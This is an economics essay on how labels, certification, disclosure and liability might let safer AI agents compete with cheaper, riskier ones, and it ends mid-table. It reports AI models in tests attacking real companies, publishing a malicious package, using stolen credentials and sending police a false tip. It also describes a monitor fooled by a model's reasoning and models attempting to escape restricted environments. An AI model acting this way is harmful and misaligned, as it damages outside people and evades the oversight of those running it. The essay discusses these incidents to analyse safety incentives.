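# Can market signals make safer AI agents competitive against cheaper, riskier ones?

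## Why buyers cannot tell a safe AI agent from a risky one

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases. A chatbot drafts an email for its user to send, whereas an agent sends the email itself. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a survey of the economics of AI agents by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes agents that search, negotiate and pay on behalf of a person or a firm. Some sellers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, train the large models their agents run on. Others, such as Harvey and Sierra, customise a model that somebody else trained.

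A safe agent is one that is unlikely to harm its buyer or others while doing its work. Making an agent safer usually costs money, because the developer pays for extra training, testing and monitoring. The safer agent may also be slower or stop more often to ask permission. The seller must recover the added costs in the price, and buyers will pay more only if they can tell what they are getting for the money.

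A buyer can see an agent's price and features, and can learn within an afternoon how fast it works and whether it finishes the job. Some risks stay hidden, however. The agent may delete a database once in several thousand tasks, leak confidential data without leaving any trace in the work it returns, or damage the systems of an outside company the buyer has never heard of. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for reliable information about agents' performance, and add that buyers will rightly worry about sellers who tune their products to the published tests.

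### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a search good before paying, as with the colour of a shirt, and an experience good after using it, as with a restaurant meal. A buyer cannot judge a credence good well even after using it. Phillip Nelson distinguished the first two in 1970, and Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the third in 1973. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research on how buyers learn about quality, gives the example of a hospital patient who leaves in worse health and cannot tell whether the staff were to blame.

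A single agent has all three kinds of qualities. Its price and features are search qualities, its speed and competence are experience qualities, and its safety is mostly a credence quality, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a buyer thinks an agent is equally likely to have a 1% or a 7% chance of a serious accident in a year. After one year without an accident, the probability that the agent is the safer kind rises, by Bayes' rule, to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.93), or about 52%. Ten years without an accident would raise it only to 65%, and no agent of the present kind has been on the market that long. An accident is also hard to interpret, because the cause may be the agent, the buyer's instructions or the surrounding software.

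### Who found out about the 2026 incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In response, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports the results.

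The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside firm called Irregular had built, gave it access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public Python package repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased Anthropic research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

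Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything, although the earliest incident dated from April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the news the same day, relying on the company's account. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which the July search had missed. It came to light only when staff were assembling records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. A far wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

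In the autumn, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed further behaviour on real websites, some run by US government agencies, such as exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and bypassing a restriction to reach paid data. The company judged the impact minimal. In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The website filed the tip as spam, and the police learned of it from Anthropic in October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic also cut live web access for all its internal tests, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026).

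In one clear exception to this pattern of self-disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published its own report on Mythos 5 on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise in 9 of the institute's 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations.

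None of this measures the risk to an ordinary customer. The cybersecurity tests left out the safeguards that ship with the products, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in normal use. But the episode suggests how much customers depend on the seller for information. Apart from the British report, they had mainly what the seller had chosen to look for and publish, and even the seller's interpretation changed. In July, the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' disposition to behave as intended. By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real, and had acted recklessly.

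### The lemons argument

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars), explains how hidden quality affects a market. His argument also applies to AI agents. In a hypothetical market, four sellers offer agents that do the same work, worth $1,000 a year to any buyer, and a serious accident costs the buyer $10,000. The agents differ in how often accidents happen and in how much they cost to supply.

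| Seller | Yearly chance of an accident | Buyer's expected loss | Worth to the buyer | Cost to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | $100 | $900 | $750 |
| B | 3% | $300 | $700 | $560 |
| C | 5% | $500 | $500 | $420 |
| D | 7% | $700 | $300 | $250 |

If buyers could see the accident rates, all four agents would sell. A's would produce the largest gain, $150 a year for buyer and seller to share. Each step up in safety costs less than the losses it prevents.

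If the accident rates are hidden, buyers know the mix of agents on offer but not which is which, so they pay at most what the average agent is worth, $600. A cannot cover its cost of $750 and withdraws. Buyers realise that the best agent has gone and now pay at most $500, the average value of the remaining three, which is too little for B. When B leaves, the average falls to $400, and C, whose cost is $420, leaves too. Only D is left, selling at $300. This happens even though nobody has lied and some buyers would still pay $900 for A's agent if they could recognise it.

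The market does not always collapse completely. If A's cost had been $590, all four sellers would have stayed in business at a price of $600, with A earning $10 and D earning $350. But sellers would still earn more by being like D. Real buyers also know somewhat more than the buyers in this example. They rely on brands and their own experience, which Dranove and Jin describe as perhaps the most common assurances of quality, but rarely sufficient.

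The table also leaves out losses to anyone other than the buyer, such as the outsiders harmed in the Claude incidents. If every accident did another $10,000 of damage to strangers, a self-interested buyer with perfect information would still pay only $900 for A's agent, unless the law or the contract made the buyer or the seller liable for that damage. Better information can therefore solve the lemons problem and still leave third-party harm (harm to people other than the buyer and seller) underpriced.

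### Cutting safety after the sale

An agent usually runs on its seller's computers or on a model the seller can replace, so the seller can change its quality at any time during the contract, whereas a used car's quality is set before the sale. Economists call the resulting temptation moral hazard. Suppose A persuades a buyer to pay $900 and then quietly lowers its spending to D's level. A saves $500 a year, and the yearly chance of an accident rises from 1% to 7%. The buyer will still see no accident in 93 years out of 100, and if one does happen, A can blame bad luck, because safe agents have accidents too.

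A safer agent can lose out without anyone acting in bad faith, because a gain in usability can be easier to notice than a loss of safety. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 before release. One practised on exercises that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and was rewarded only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. The other skipped those exercises and was also penalised for asking needless clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable. It did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. The company released it, expecting customers to prefer it too. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. In a later comparison, a version with more training of this kind averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased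 reasoning, where 1 is best, against about 4.1 for the released model.

Successive versions under one brand can behave very differently. In simulated coding tasks that tempted models to break out of a restricted environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to do so in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59% and its successor Mythos 5.1 in none. A customer whose supplier moved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 would have had no ready way to see the improvement, or to see a decline if the new version had been worse.

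### Why safe sellers cannot simply say so

Announcing that its agent is safe won't set A apart, because D can make the same claim for free. But suppose sellers can also prove their accident rates for free. Dranove and Jin trace the following argument to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981. A proves its rate and charges up to $900. B, C and D remain silent, and their agents are worth $500 on average, so B gains by proving that its own is worth $700. The average for C and D is then $400, so C proves that its agent is worth $500. D has nothing to gain from proof and stays silent. Buyers infer that its agent is the worst, so they know every seller's quality without any law requiring disclosure. Economists call this process unravelling.

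In practice, many sellers disclose nothing. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, and several may not hold for AI agents. One is that disclosure costs nothing. If proof costs $120 a year, A and B still buy it, but C would have only $380 left after paying for it, less than its cost of $420, so it drops out even though its agent is worth having. This fits Dranove and Jin's observation that highly ranked hospitals advertise their rankings while average ones don't.

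Buyers must also interpret a seller's silence correctly. Restaurants have usually not published their hygiene reports until regulators forced them to, and patients may still believe their hospital is above average when it has disclosed nothing. A firm shopping for an agent could likewise take a lack of reported incidents for a clean record, when the seller may never have looked for any. Forcing sellers to publish does not fully solve this problem, because a seller that must disclose everything it finds has a reason to search less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. Similarly, a developer that searches 481 million transcripts risks finding more bad news than a rival that doesn't search its own.

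Competition can also discourage disclosure. Where two sellers dominate a market, both may prefer to keep buyers unsure about quality, because a clear ranking would intensify price competition. A whole industry may stay quiet if the facts would put customers off the product. Dranove and Jin give this as the reason all cigarette manufacturers are reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some cigarettes are less harmful than others. The theory also treats quality as a single scale from worst to best, but an agent that never deletes files may still leak data. A seller judged on file deletion has reason to spend less on preventing leaks.

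The hardest assumption to defend is probably that sellers know how safe their own agents are. Anthropic concedes that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. When it ran one of its existing monitoring systems on the record of the Mythos 5 attack, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning treated the internet as a simulation, and this led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. With the reasoning removed, the system flagged about 50%. Cheaper tests and disclosure rules can fix some of the other problems, but sellers cannot publish an accident rate that nobody has managed to measure.

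### Four remedies

Economists have studied four ways to help buyers tell safe sellers from risky ones. In signalling, the safe seller does something that a risky one would find too expensive to copy, such as promising to pay for accidents. In testing by the buyer, the customer tests the agent before trusting it with anything valuable. In certification, an outside body examines the seller and issues a certificate, rating or label. The forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories began doing this for electrical devices, for a fee, in 1894. Reputation relies on a public record of past dealings, which later buyers, including agents that buy from other agents, can use to learn what happened to earlier buyers.

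## When a safety label repays the cost of being safe

A label is any certificate, audit report or badge that a seller either has or doesn't have. It sets safe sellers apart only if it is harder for risky sellers to get. How much harder it must be for them depends on what safety costs, what buyers will pay for it and how often the test misjudges a seller.

### What buyers can learn from a label

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives the basic condition from Bayes' rule. A buyer starts with some belief about how likely a seller is to be safe. After seeing the label, the buyer should revise that belief to:

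P(safe | label) = P(label | safe) × P(safe) / [P(label | safe) × P(safe) + P(label | risky) × P(risky)]

A label raises a buyer's belief that a seller is safe exactly when safe sellers pass the test more often than risky ones, or P(label | safe) > P(label | risky). A test that passes 90% of both groups is therefore uninformative, while one that passes only 5% of safe sellers is informative if it passes 1% of risky ones. Real labels can fail this condition. Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe, the best-known privacy seal of the time, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

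Suppose half the sellers in a market offer a safe agent and half offer a risky one. The safe agent causes an incident in 1% of contracts and the risky agent in 4%, and each incident costs the buyer $1,000. Buyers therefore expect to lose $10 on a contract with a safe agent and $40 on one with a risky agent, so they would pay up to $30 more for the safe one if they could recognise it. Safety is worth having because it adds only $15 to the seller's cost per contract, less than the $30 it saves the buyer on average.

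A certifier tests all 100 sellers in a market, half of which are safe. The test passes 90% of the safe sellers and 40% of the risky ones (the false-pass rate), so 45 safe and 20 risky sellers get the label. A labelled seller then has a 69% chance of being safe, up from 50% before the test, and an unlabelled seller has a 14% chance.

### The premium and the reward

The price premium is the extra amount buyers pay for a labelled agent. Buyers expect to lose $19.23 on a contract with a labelled seller and $35.71 on one with an unlabelled seller, so the premium is $16.48. This exceeds the $15 cost of safety, and a seller might conclude that being safe is profitable.

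It doesn't, because some risky sellers collect the premium too. A safe seller gets the label 90% of the time and earns $14.84 from it on average. A risky seller gets it 40% of the time and earns $6.59 without spending anything on safety. Being safe brings in only the difference, $8.24:

reward for being safe = (pass rate of safe sellers − pass rate of risky sellers) × premium

Safety pays when this reward exceeds its extra cost. A stricter test, with a false-pass rate of 10%, changes the answer.

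| | 40% false-pass rate | 10% false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled sellers that are safe | 69% | 90% |
| Unlabelled sellers that are safe | 14% | 10% |
| Premium | $16.48 | $24.00 |
| Gap in pass rates | 50 points | 80 points |
| Reward for being safe | $8.24 | $19.20 |
| Extra cost of safety | $15.00 | $15.00 |

The gap in pass rates counts twice, since it raises both the premium and the safe seller's advantage in collecting it. Let s be the share of sellers that are safe, p and f the pass rates of safe and risky sellers, d the buyer's saving from a safe agent ($30 here), and L the share of all sellers with the label, which is sp + (1 − s)f. Then:

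premium = d × s(1 − s)(p − f) / [L(1 − L)]

The reward is this premium multiplied again by (p − f). If the false-pass rate rose from 10% to 50%, p − f would halve, but the reward would fall by 70%, to $5.71. In this market, safety stops paying when the false-pass rate reaches about 20%. To show whether safety pays, a study therefore needs to measure the pass rates as well as the premium, and the pass rate of risky sellers is usually the hardest number to find.

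Buyers' beliefs about the test also matter. If they mistake the weak test for the strict one, they pay a premium of $24, but the safe seller's reward is only $12 because risky sellers pass so often. If they mistake the strict test for the weak one, the premium is $16.48 and the reward is $13.19. In both cases the reward doesn't cover the cost of being safe, even though the strict test would be good enough if buyers judged it correctly.

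Buyers' attitudes to risk can also change the premium. In the model of *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025), errors in the test narrow the gap between what buyers will pay for certified and uncertified goods. These errors can't make certification more profitable if buyers are risk-neutral, but a small amount of error can raise sellers' profits if buyers mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains.

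Safety is also a matter of degree. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI agents, models a developer that chooses how much to invest in lowering its agent's risk. A certifier then measures that risk with some error. More investment raises the chance of passing, and the size of that increase matters in the same way as the gap in pass rates when agents are simply safe or unsafe. A certifier that wants to be more confident of its verdict has to set a stricter standard. Some unsafe agents still pass, so the paper recommends monitoring, liability and rules for suspending an agent after certification.

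### How many sellers are already safe

The example so far assumes that half of sellers are safe, but sellers choose whether to be safe, and their choices change the reward. If only one seller in ten is safe, half of the labelled sellers are risky ones that passed even the strict test, and the reward drops to $11.70. When nearly every seller is safe, buyers attribute a missing label to bad luck, so having a label again earns a seller little. Under the strict test, safety pays only when between 17% and 83% of sellers are safe.

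A market that starts with very few safe sellers can therefore stay that way, even though the same test would support a mostly safe market if more sellers were safe at the start. Under the weak test, no starting share of safe sellers is enough, because the reward never rises above about $8.60. Bertola describes a similar link in *Equilibrium Failure Rates in Tests of Endogenous Competence*, where people choose how competent to become before taking an imprecise test. The premium for passing plausibly depends on the expected difference in competence between those who pass and those who fail, which depends on how everyone has responded to the test.

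### What a test fee can do

A non-refundable fee can keep risky sellers from applying. If the fee works out to $5 per contract, a risky seller facing the strict test won't apply, because a 10% chance of a label worth $24 brings in only $2.40 on average. A safe seller still applies because it expects $21.60.

Once risky sellers stay away, every labelled seller is safe, and the premium rises to $27.27. Even then, a risky seller's chance of passing is worth only $2.73. The reward for being safe is 90% of the premium, less the fee, or about $19.55, slightly more than before. The fee also helps the market that was stuck with one safe seller in ten, raising the reward there from $11.70 to $21.70.

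A fee can make up for some inaccuracy in a test, but not enough to make the weak test work. Under that test, the same fee doesn't keep risky sellers from applying, because a 40% chance of the $16.48 premium is worth $6.59 to them. A fee of $11 would keep them out, but safe sellers would then gain only $13.55, less than the cost of safety.

*The Welfare Cost of Signaling* (Yang and Harstad, 2017) studies a similar fee in a job market. Able applicants pay it because they are likely to do well on a small test, while less able applicants face the same fee with worse odds and don't apply. This can work even if the test is quite unreliable. The fee goes to somebody else, so society loses nothing, whereas time spent earning an otherwise useless qualification is gone. However, the applicants' abilities are fixed. The $11 fee can separate existing safe sellers from risky ones, but it can't persuade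 a risky seller to spend $15 on becoming safe, because that takes a stronger incentive.

*Imperfect certification in a Bertrand duopoly* (2019) shows that when two sellers compete on price, high and low quality can separate even if the certification test is free, because each seller's best price depends on the other's.

Making the test harder may not discourage weak applicants either. *Equilibrium Self-Selection in Pass-Fail Tests* (Bertola, 2026) finds that as an already difficult test gets harder, taking it can become more attractive to people who are likely to fail. Employers in that model see failures as well as passes, and failing a very hard test is probably only weak evidence against a candidate. In the worked example, buyers see only whether a seller has the label, so the market would be closer to Bertola's if the certifier also published failures.

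### Harm to people outside the contract

All these calculations include only the buyer's losses. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that market forces often lead firms to make products safer even without liability, because sales may fall if the products harm consumers. In the product safety model in *Markets Torts and Social Inefficiency* (2005), consumers likewise reduce what they will pay by the uncompensated losses they expect. This market pressure doesn't extend to harm to strangers, as the lemons example showed.

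Now suppose each incident also costs outsiders $2,000, and safety costs $35 per contract instead of $15. A safe agent prevents three incidents in every 100 contracts, which saves buyers and outsiders an average of $90 per contract, so safety is worth the $35. But buyers get only $30 of that saving, so even a perfect label, which every safe seller gets and no risky one does, earns a premium of $30. The safe seller therefore loses $5 on each contract.

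The same happens at any cost of safety between $30 and $90, however good the test is. Labels should therefore work better against some agent failures than others. A buyer has much more reason to pay for an agent that won't delete the buyer's own database than for one that won't break into a stranger's.

Buyers who care about losses to outsiders would pay somewhat more. Under the perfect label, safety would repay its cost if buyers valued each dollar of those losses at a little over 8 cents. Under the strict test, they would have to value it at about 41 cents, because errors in the test reduce this part of the premium too.

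Liability can make the buyer count the whole $90. In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2004) show that making buyers pay for the harm they do to others is more efficient than making the manufacturer pay, provided the buyers can afford it. An accurate test would still be necessary, because with the full $90 at stake for the buyer, the reward is $57.60 under the strict test but only about $24.70 under the weak one, which is still less than the $35 that safety costs.

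### Who keeps the premium

In the worked example, the seller gets everything buyers will pay for safety. A large customer may bargain for part of it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one language-model provider that sells to several competing firms. The firms bear the cost of accidents, through lost reputation or fines. The provider bears none directly, but a safer model saves the firms money, so they will pay more for access to it.

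This model has no certificate and needs none, because the firms see how much the provider has invested before they negotiate the fee. The provider may still invest less than is best for the industry as a whole, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the gain. If the seller in the worked example kept only half the premium under the strict test, its reward would fall from $19.20 to $9.60, which would no longer cover the cost of being safe.

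Customers in Tsoy's model can also make the system safer by training it further on their own data. Competition generally drives them to do more of this than would maximise the industry's profit. When the provider invests more in safety, customers invest less, but the total doesn't fall. Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike and that more training data makes accidents rarer in a predictable way. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, so its results apply to ordinary errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice.

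### When only some buyers understand the label

A truthful certificate can fail because too few buyers know what it means. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models this problem. Two AI providers each choose between a cheap, less reliable system and a reliable one that is slower, costs more to run and requires a fixed investment. The reliable provider can buy certification, and the more it spends, the larger the share of buyers who understand the certificate. The two providers then compete on price. Buyers who understand the certificate take the full value of reliability into account, while the others see only the higher price and slower service.

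In the worked example, a safe agent is worth $30 more to the buyer and costs $15 more to supply. Suppose it is also slower, which buyers count as a $3 loss. According to the model's formulas, the safer provider then gains nothing from its investment unless more than 60% of buyers understand the certificate, even if certification and development are free. Below that share, the advantage buyers see is, on average, smaller than the extra cost of supplying the agent.

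If only half the buyers understand the certificate and more spending wouldn't help, the outcome is what Zhang and colleagues call a quality trap. Suppose each provider's most loyal customers would need a $10 advantage to switch. If both providers stay cheap, each earns $5 per buyer in the market. A provider that alone became safe would earn $4.05 before any fixed investment, so neither does. Yet a lone safe provider would serve 45% of the market and create $12 of value for each customer it served, so society would be better off with one as long as the fixed investment was less than about $5.37 per buyer in the market. If all buyers understood the certificate, the safe provider would earn $9.80 and would gain from becoming safe if the fixed investment were less than $4.80.

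For other values of the fixed cost, the model can produce two safe providers or one of each kind. In some cases, either two cheap or two safe providers can persist because neither would gain by switching alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that common standards for testing and reporting can help by making certificates easier to understand. Liability works even when buyers don't understand the certificates at all, because it affects the provider's costs. A ban on the cheap system makes both providers invest, which is worthwhile only if the net gain per buyer, $12 here, exceeds the two fixed investments combined.

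The model makes strong assumptions. Its certificates are always true, a cheap provider can never get one, and buyers who don't understand a certificate also draw no conclusion from its absence. There are only two providers and a single period, and outsiders are never harmed. The model also contains no data on how many buyers of AI understand the certificates they see. It may underestimate how well business customers understand them, since one competent purchasing department can read a report for thousands of employees.

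### How a label can hurt the sellers without one

A label can also make a market worse, even if it is accurate. In the lemons example with sellers A to D, all four could stay in business at a price of $600 if A's agent, the safest, cost $590 to supply. Trade then created $580 of value a year. If a certifier then offers a label that only A can get, A leaves the common pool and sells at $900. B and C drop out, as they did when A withdrew in the original example, leaving only A and D. The value created falls to $360, minus the certifier's fee. A still gains from the label if the fee is below $300.

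Creane, Jeitschko and Sim (2019), in *Welfare Effects of Certification under Latent Adverse Selection*, analyse how certification can damage the uncertified market when good and bad products initially sell together without the bad driving out the good. Buyers differ in how much they value quality, so certification also helps by directing the better products to the people who value them most. This benefit always outweighs the damage when certification is perfect and free, but the damage can be greater if the test is costly or misses many good producers.

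In one case of their model, half the producers are good, and making a good product costs a quarter of what it is worth to the buyer who values it most. Their formulas imply that a free test lowers total welfare if it recognises fewer than about 76% of good producers. A perfect test lowers welfare once its fee exceeds half the cost of making the product. But every good producer keeps applying until the fee reaches twice that cost, so high demand for a certificate is no evidence that it raises total welfare.

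Several assumptions limit how far this applies to AI agents. Sellers can't change their quality in the model, so it leaves out the main hope for a safety label, that risky sellers will become safer to get it. The test never passes a bad product, sellers can't take it twice, and certifiers compete until the fee just covers their costs. The many small producers can't influence the price, unlike the few large companies that supply the leading AI models. The model also assumes that bad products don't hurt anyone outside the sale.

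Mason (2009), in *Certification of Socially Responsible Behavior*, also finds that an imperfect environmental label, which greener firms are more likely to get, probably increases the share of green products but can raise or lower welfare. For AI agents, the danger of lowering welfare is greatest where decent sellers fall just short of a single pass mark. In the four-seller market, a certificate that reported each agent's accident rate would have kept B and C in business if it had cost less than $80.

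## What certified sellers have earned in other markets

The $24 premium in the worked example followed from assumed accident rates. Researchers have measured the premium that labeled sellers earn in several real markets, but they have rarely measured how often bad sellers get the label. Most of their results therefore show only the premium, not the full reward for being safe.

### A badge on eBay

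In September 2009, eBay's British site began putting a "Top Rated Seller" badge on the listings of its most reliable sellers. Under the original criteria, which eBay has since changed, a business needed at least 100 sales or £2,000 of revenue in the past year, 98% positive feedback, an average of 4.6 out of 5 on buyers' detailed ratings, and very few ratings of 1 or 2. Buyers could look up a seller's averages, but only eBay could see how often a seller had received those very low ratings, so the badge gave buyers information they could not easily find themselves.

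Sellers could gain or lose eBay's certification badge overnight when eBay reviewed them on the 20th of each month, while still selling the same goods. In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2014) used this timing to make 1.6 million comparisons in which one seller listed an identical item with and without the badge. The comparisons covered nearly 23,000 sellers and more than 8,000 product categories. Since the seller, the item and, in most of the analysis, the price were the same, a difference in sales very probably came from the badge.

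Without the badge, 27% of listings ended in a sale. The badge raised the chance of a sale by about 8%, or 7% after allowing for the better position eBay gave badged listings in its search results. Elfenbein and colleagues calculate from buyers' sensitivity to price that buyers would have paid about 7% more for a badged item, or £0.89 on an item priced at £14.

On average, sellers left their posted prices unchanged when they gained the badge, rather than charging the extra 7%. They benefited through additional sales, worth an estimated £26.8 million in the first year, or about £1,110 for each certified seller. These figures are revenue, and the profit was smaller. A seller with £100 of sales might keep £30 after paying for the goods. The badge increased the number of units sold by about 4%, which would add £1.20 to that seller's profit. Raising prices by 7% and selling the same number of units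 would add £7.

For an AI agent, the difference matters most when safety adds to the cost of every contract, as in the worked example, because extra sales can't recover a cost that grows with each sale. They can help recover a fixed cost, such as a round of safety training, by spreading it over more customers.

A 7% premium is also small next to some of the safety costs in the earlier examples. In the four-seller market, moving from C's level of safety to B's cost $140 on an agent worth $500, or 28%. But the buyer of a £14 item on eBay could rarely lose much more than £14. A firm that gives an agent access to its customer records has far more to lose, and might pay a much larger premium for a label it trusted.

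### Where the badge earned more

The badge's effect was about 50% larger in categories where 14% of listings had one than in categories where 31% did. Elfenbein and colleagues suggest that badges are rare where reliable service is difficult, as with goods that break in the post, so buyers there have more reason to worry about a seller without one. This explanation assumes that unreliable sellers don't get badges. If many did, a rare badge could be worth little, as in the worked example with one safe seller in ten.

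The badge's benefit was 45% larger for sellers with short feedback records than for those with long ones, because a long record of buyers' ratings gave much the same information as the badge. Safety certificates for AI agents may stay valuable for longer, because even a long record is weak evidence about rare accidents.

The badge also seemed to earn almost twice as much in less concentrated categories. The study measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of sellers' market shares. It compared categories about as concentrated as a market of 85 equal-sized sellers with ones about as concentrated as a market of 16. This finding is the least secure of the three. The difference was only 10% when the study used the index itself instead of its logarithm, and it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis also accounted for how common badges were.

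If the pattern holds for AI, a certificate should be worth more to a start-up selling one of many similar customer-service agents than to one of the few large developers with well-known brands. But the large developers' market is much more concentrated than a typical eBay category, so the study is little help in estimating how much less they would gain.

Part of each badged seller's gain came at the expense of other sellers. When the share of badged listings in a category rose by ten percentage points, the chance of a sale fell by 0.4 points for sellers without the badge and by nearly twice as much for sellers with it. A badge worth 7% to a single seller would therefore be worth less to each seller if all of them had one.

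A certificate can also be less valuable when buyers have other protection or information. Elfenbein and colleagues cite two studies that found this. Hui and others found that the effect of eBay's American badge shrank after the company introduced a guarantee for buyers, and Xiao found that certification of childcare providers had little effect on demand when the providers already supplied other information about their quality.

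eBay's badge is most like a safety certificate for agents in that the certifier knew something buyers didn't. But eBay learned it from buyers who had noticed bad service and reported it. An agent's certifier often can't rely on such reports, because victims may not notice the harm, as happened in the Claude incidents.

### Grades that every restaurant must display

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illnesses. Food poisoning resembles an AI agent's failures more than a late parcel does, because a diner can't see into the kitchen and may not know which meal caused an illness.

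Jin and Leslie conclude that health improved partly because customers moved from dirty restaurants to clean ones, and partly because restaurants became cleaner. This is important evidence for safety labels, because the eBay study measured only how buyers reacted to a badge, while in Los Angeles the information also changed how sellers behaved. The fall in hospital admissions suggests that the restaurants did more than learn to please inspectors.

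The county's scheme was compulsory, however, and restaurants had to display even poor grades, so customers could punish the worst restaurants as well as reward the best. With a voluntary certificate for AI agents, buyers could reward certified agents but would punish uncertified ones only if they treated a missing certificate as a bad sign.

Compulsory hygiene grades led to significant improvements even though restaurants already had reputations to protect. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain and having many repeat customers both gave restaurants a reason to stay clean. But franchised restaurants, which independent owners run under the chain's name, tended to free-ride on the reputation of the rest. A firm that builds an agent on a famous developer's model may be in a similar position to the franchisee, since it benefits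 from the developer's name and bears only part of the damage if its own careless work harms that name.

Customers may also read too much into a simple grade. New York City introduced restaurant grade cards in 2010, and Kang found in *Effect of Information on Consumer Perception* that restaurants with an A got higher ratings for food, decor, service and price. The A had a larger effect than the inspection score behind it. These are correlations, and well-run restaurants may be both cleaner and better. But if diners do treat a hygiene grade as a sign of good cooking, buyers could also treat a data security certificate as assurance that an agent won't delete their files.

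### Paying for other people's benefit

A hygiene grade protects the person who chooses the restaurant. A fair-trade label promises better terms for coffee growers and doesn't improve the coffee, so it tests whether people will pay for a label that benefits someone else.

Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, ran an experiment in an American grocery chain's stores. They put a fair-trade label on the two most popular coffees in some stores and a meaningless generic label on them in others. The fair-trade label increased sales by almost 10%. In a separate price test, sales of the more expensive coffee held steady when its price rose by 8%, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% when its price rose by 9%, which would reduce revenue from it by about 24%.

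Shoppers in this experiment spent their own money, so at least some people will pay a little to benefit strangers, which is mildly encouraging for labels based on less third-party harm. But the customers who bought the cheaper coffee were unwilling to pay much for anything, and a company choosing an agent on price may well behave like them. Unlike shoppers, companies also have to justify their spending to shareholders.

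Certified producers may not keep the premium buyers pay either. In *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015) studied an association of coffee cooperatives in Central America and found that growers' average gain from certification was close to zero. Any grower that meets the standard can join, so more do when the fair-trade price is attractive. Because demand at that price is limited, each grower then sells only part of its certified crop as fair trade.

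Suppose the fair trade label adds 10 cents a pound, and certification costs growers 3 cents on every pound they produce, whether or not that pound sells as fair trade. Growers keep joining until each sells only 30% of its crop at the higher price. The premium then averages 3 cents a pound across the whole crop, just enough to cover the cost of certification.

Certified software sellers can compete away their premium by cutting prices, even though they have no unsold crop. This isn't necessarily bad for safety if only safe sellers can get the certificate. Competition may remove their extra profit, but the price can't stay below the cost of being safe for long, because some of them would leave. A test that also passes many risky sellers is more dangerous, because those sellers can cut the price until safe sellers lose money.

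### What people say they would pay for secure devices

Security labels on internet-connected household devices are probably the closest parallel to safety certificates for agents. A buyer can see a camera's picture quality but not its weak password protection, the manufacturer can change the software after the sale, and the owner may not notice a hack. Attackers can also use a hijacked device against strangers. Most of the evidence on what such labels are worth comes from surveys and experiments.

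Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, asked about 2,900 British adults to imagine buying security cameras, smart televisions, thermostats or wearable devices. ("IoT", the internet of things, means everyday objects with an internet connection.) In each of 20 choices, participants picked one of three versions of a device or none. The versions differed in price and in whether they had better functions or a security label. Each participant saw only one of seven labels.

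| Label | Effect on the odds of choosing the device, compared with no label |
|---|---|
| Good features listed, with a security icon | 5.5 times |
| Good features listed | 5.2 times |
| Grade A | 3.6 times |
| Seal of approval | 3.1 times |
| Grade D | 2.2 times |
| Poor features listed | 2.1 times |
| Grade G, the lowest | 0.8 times |

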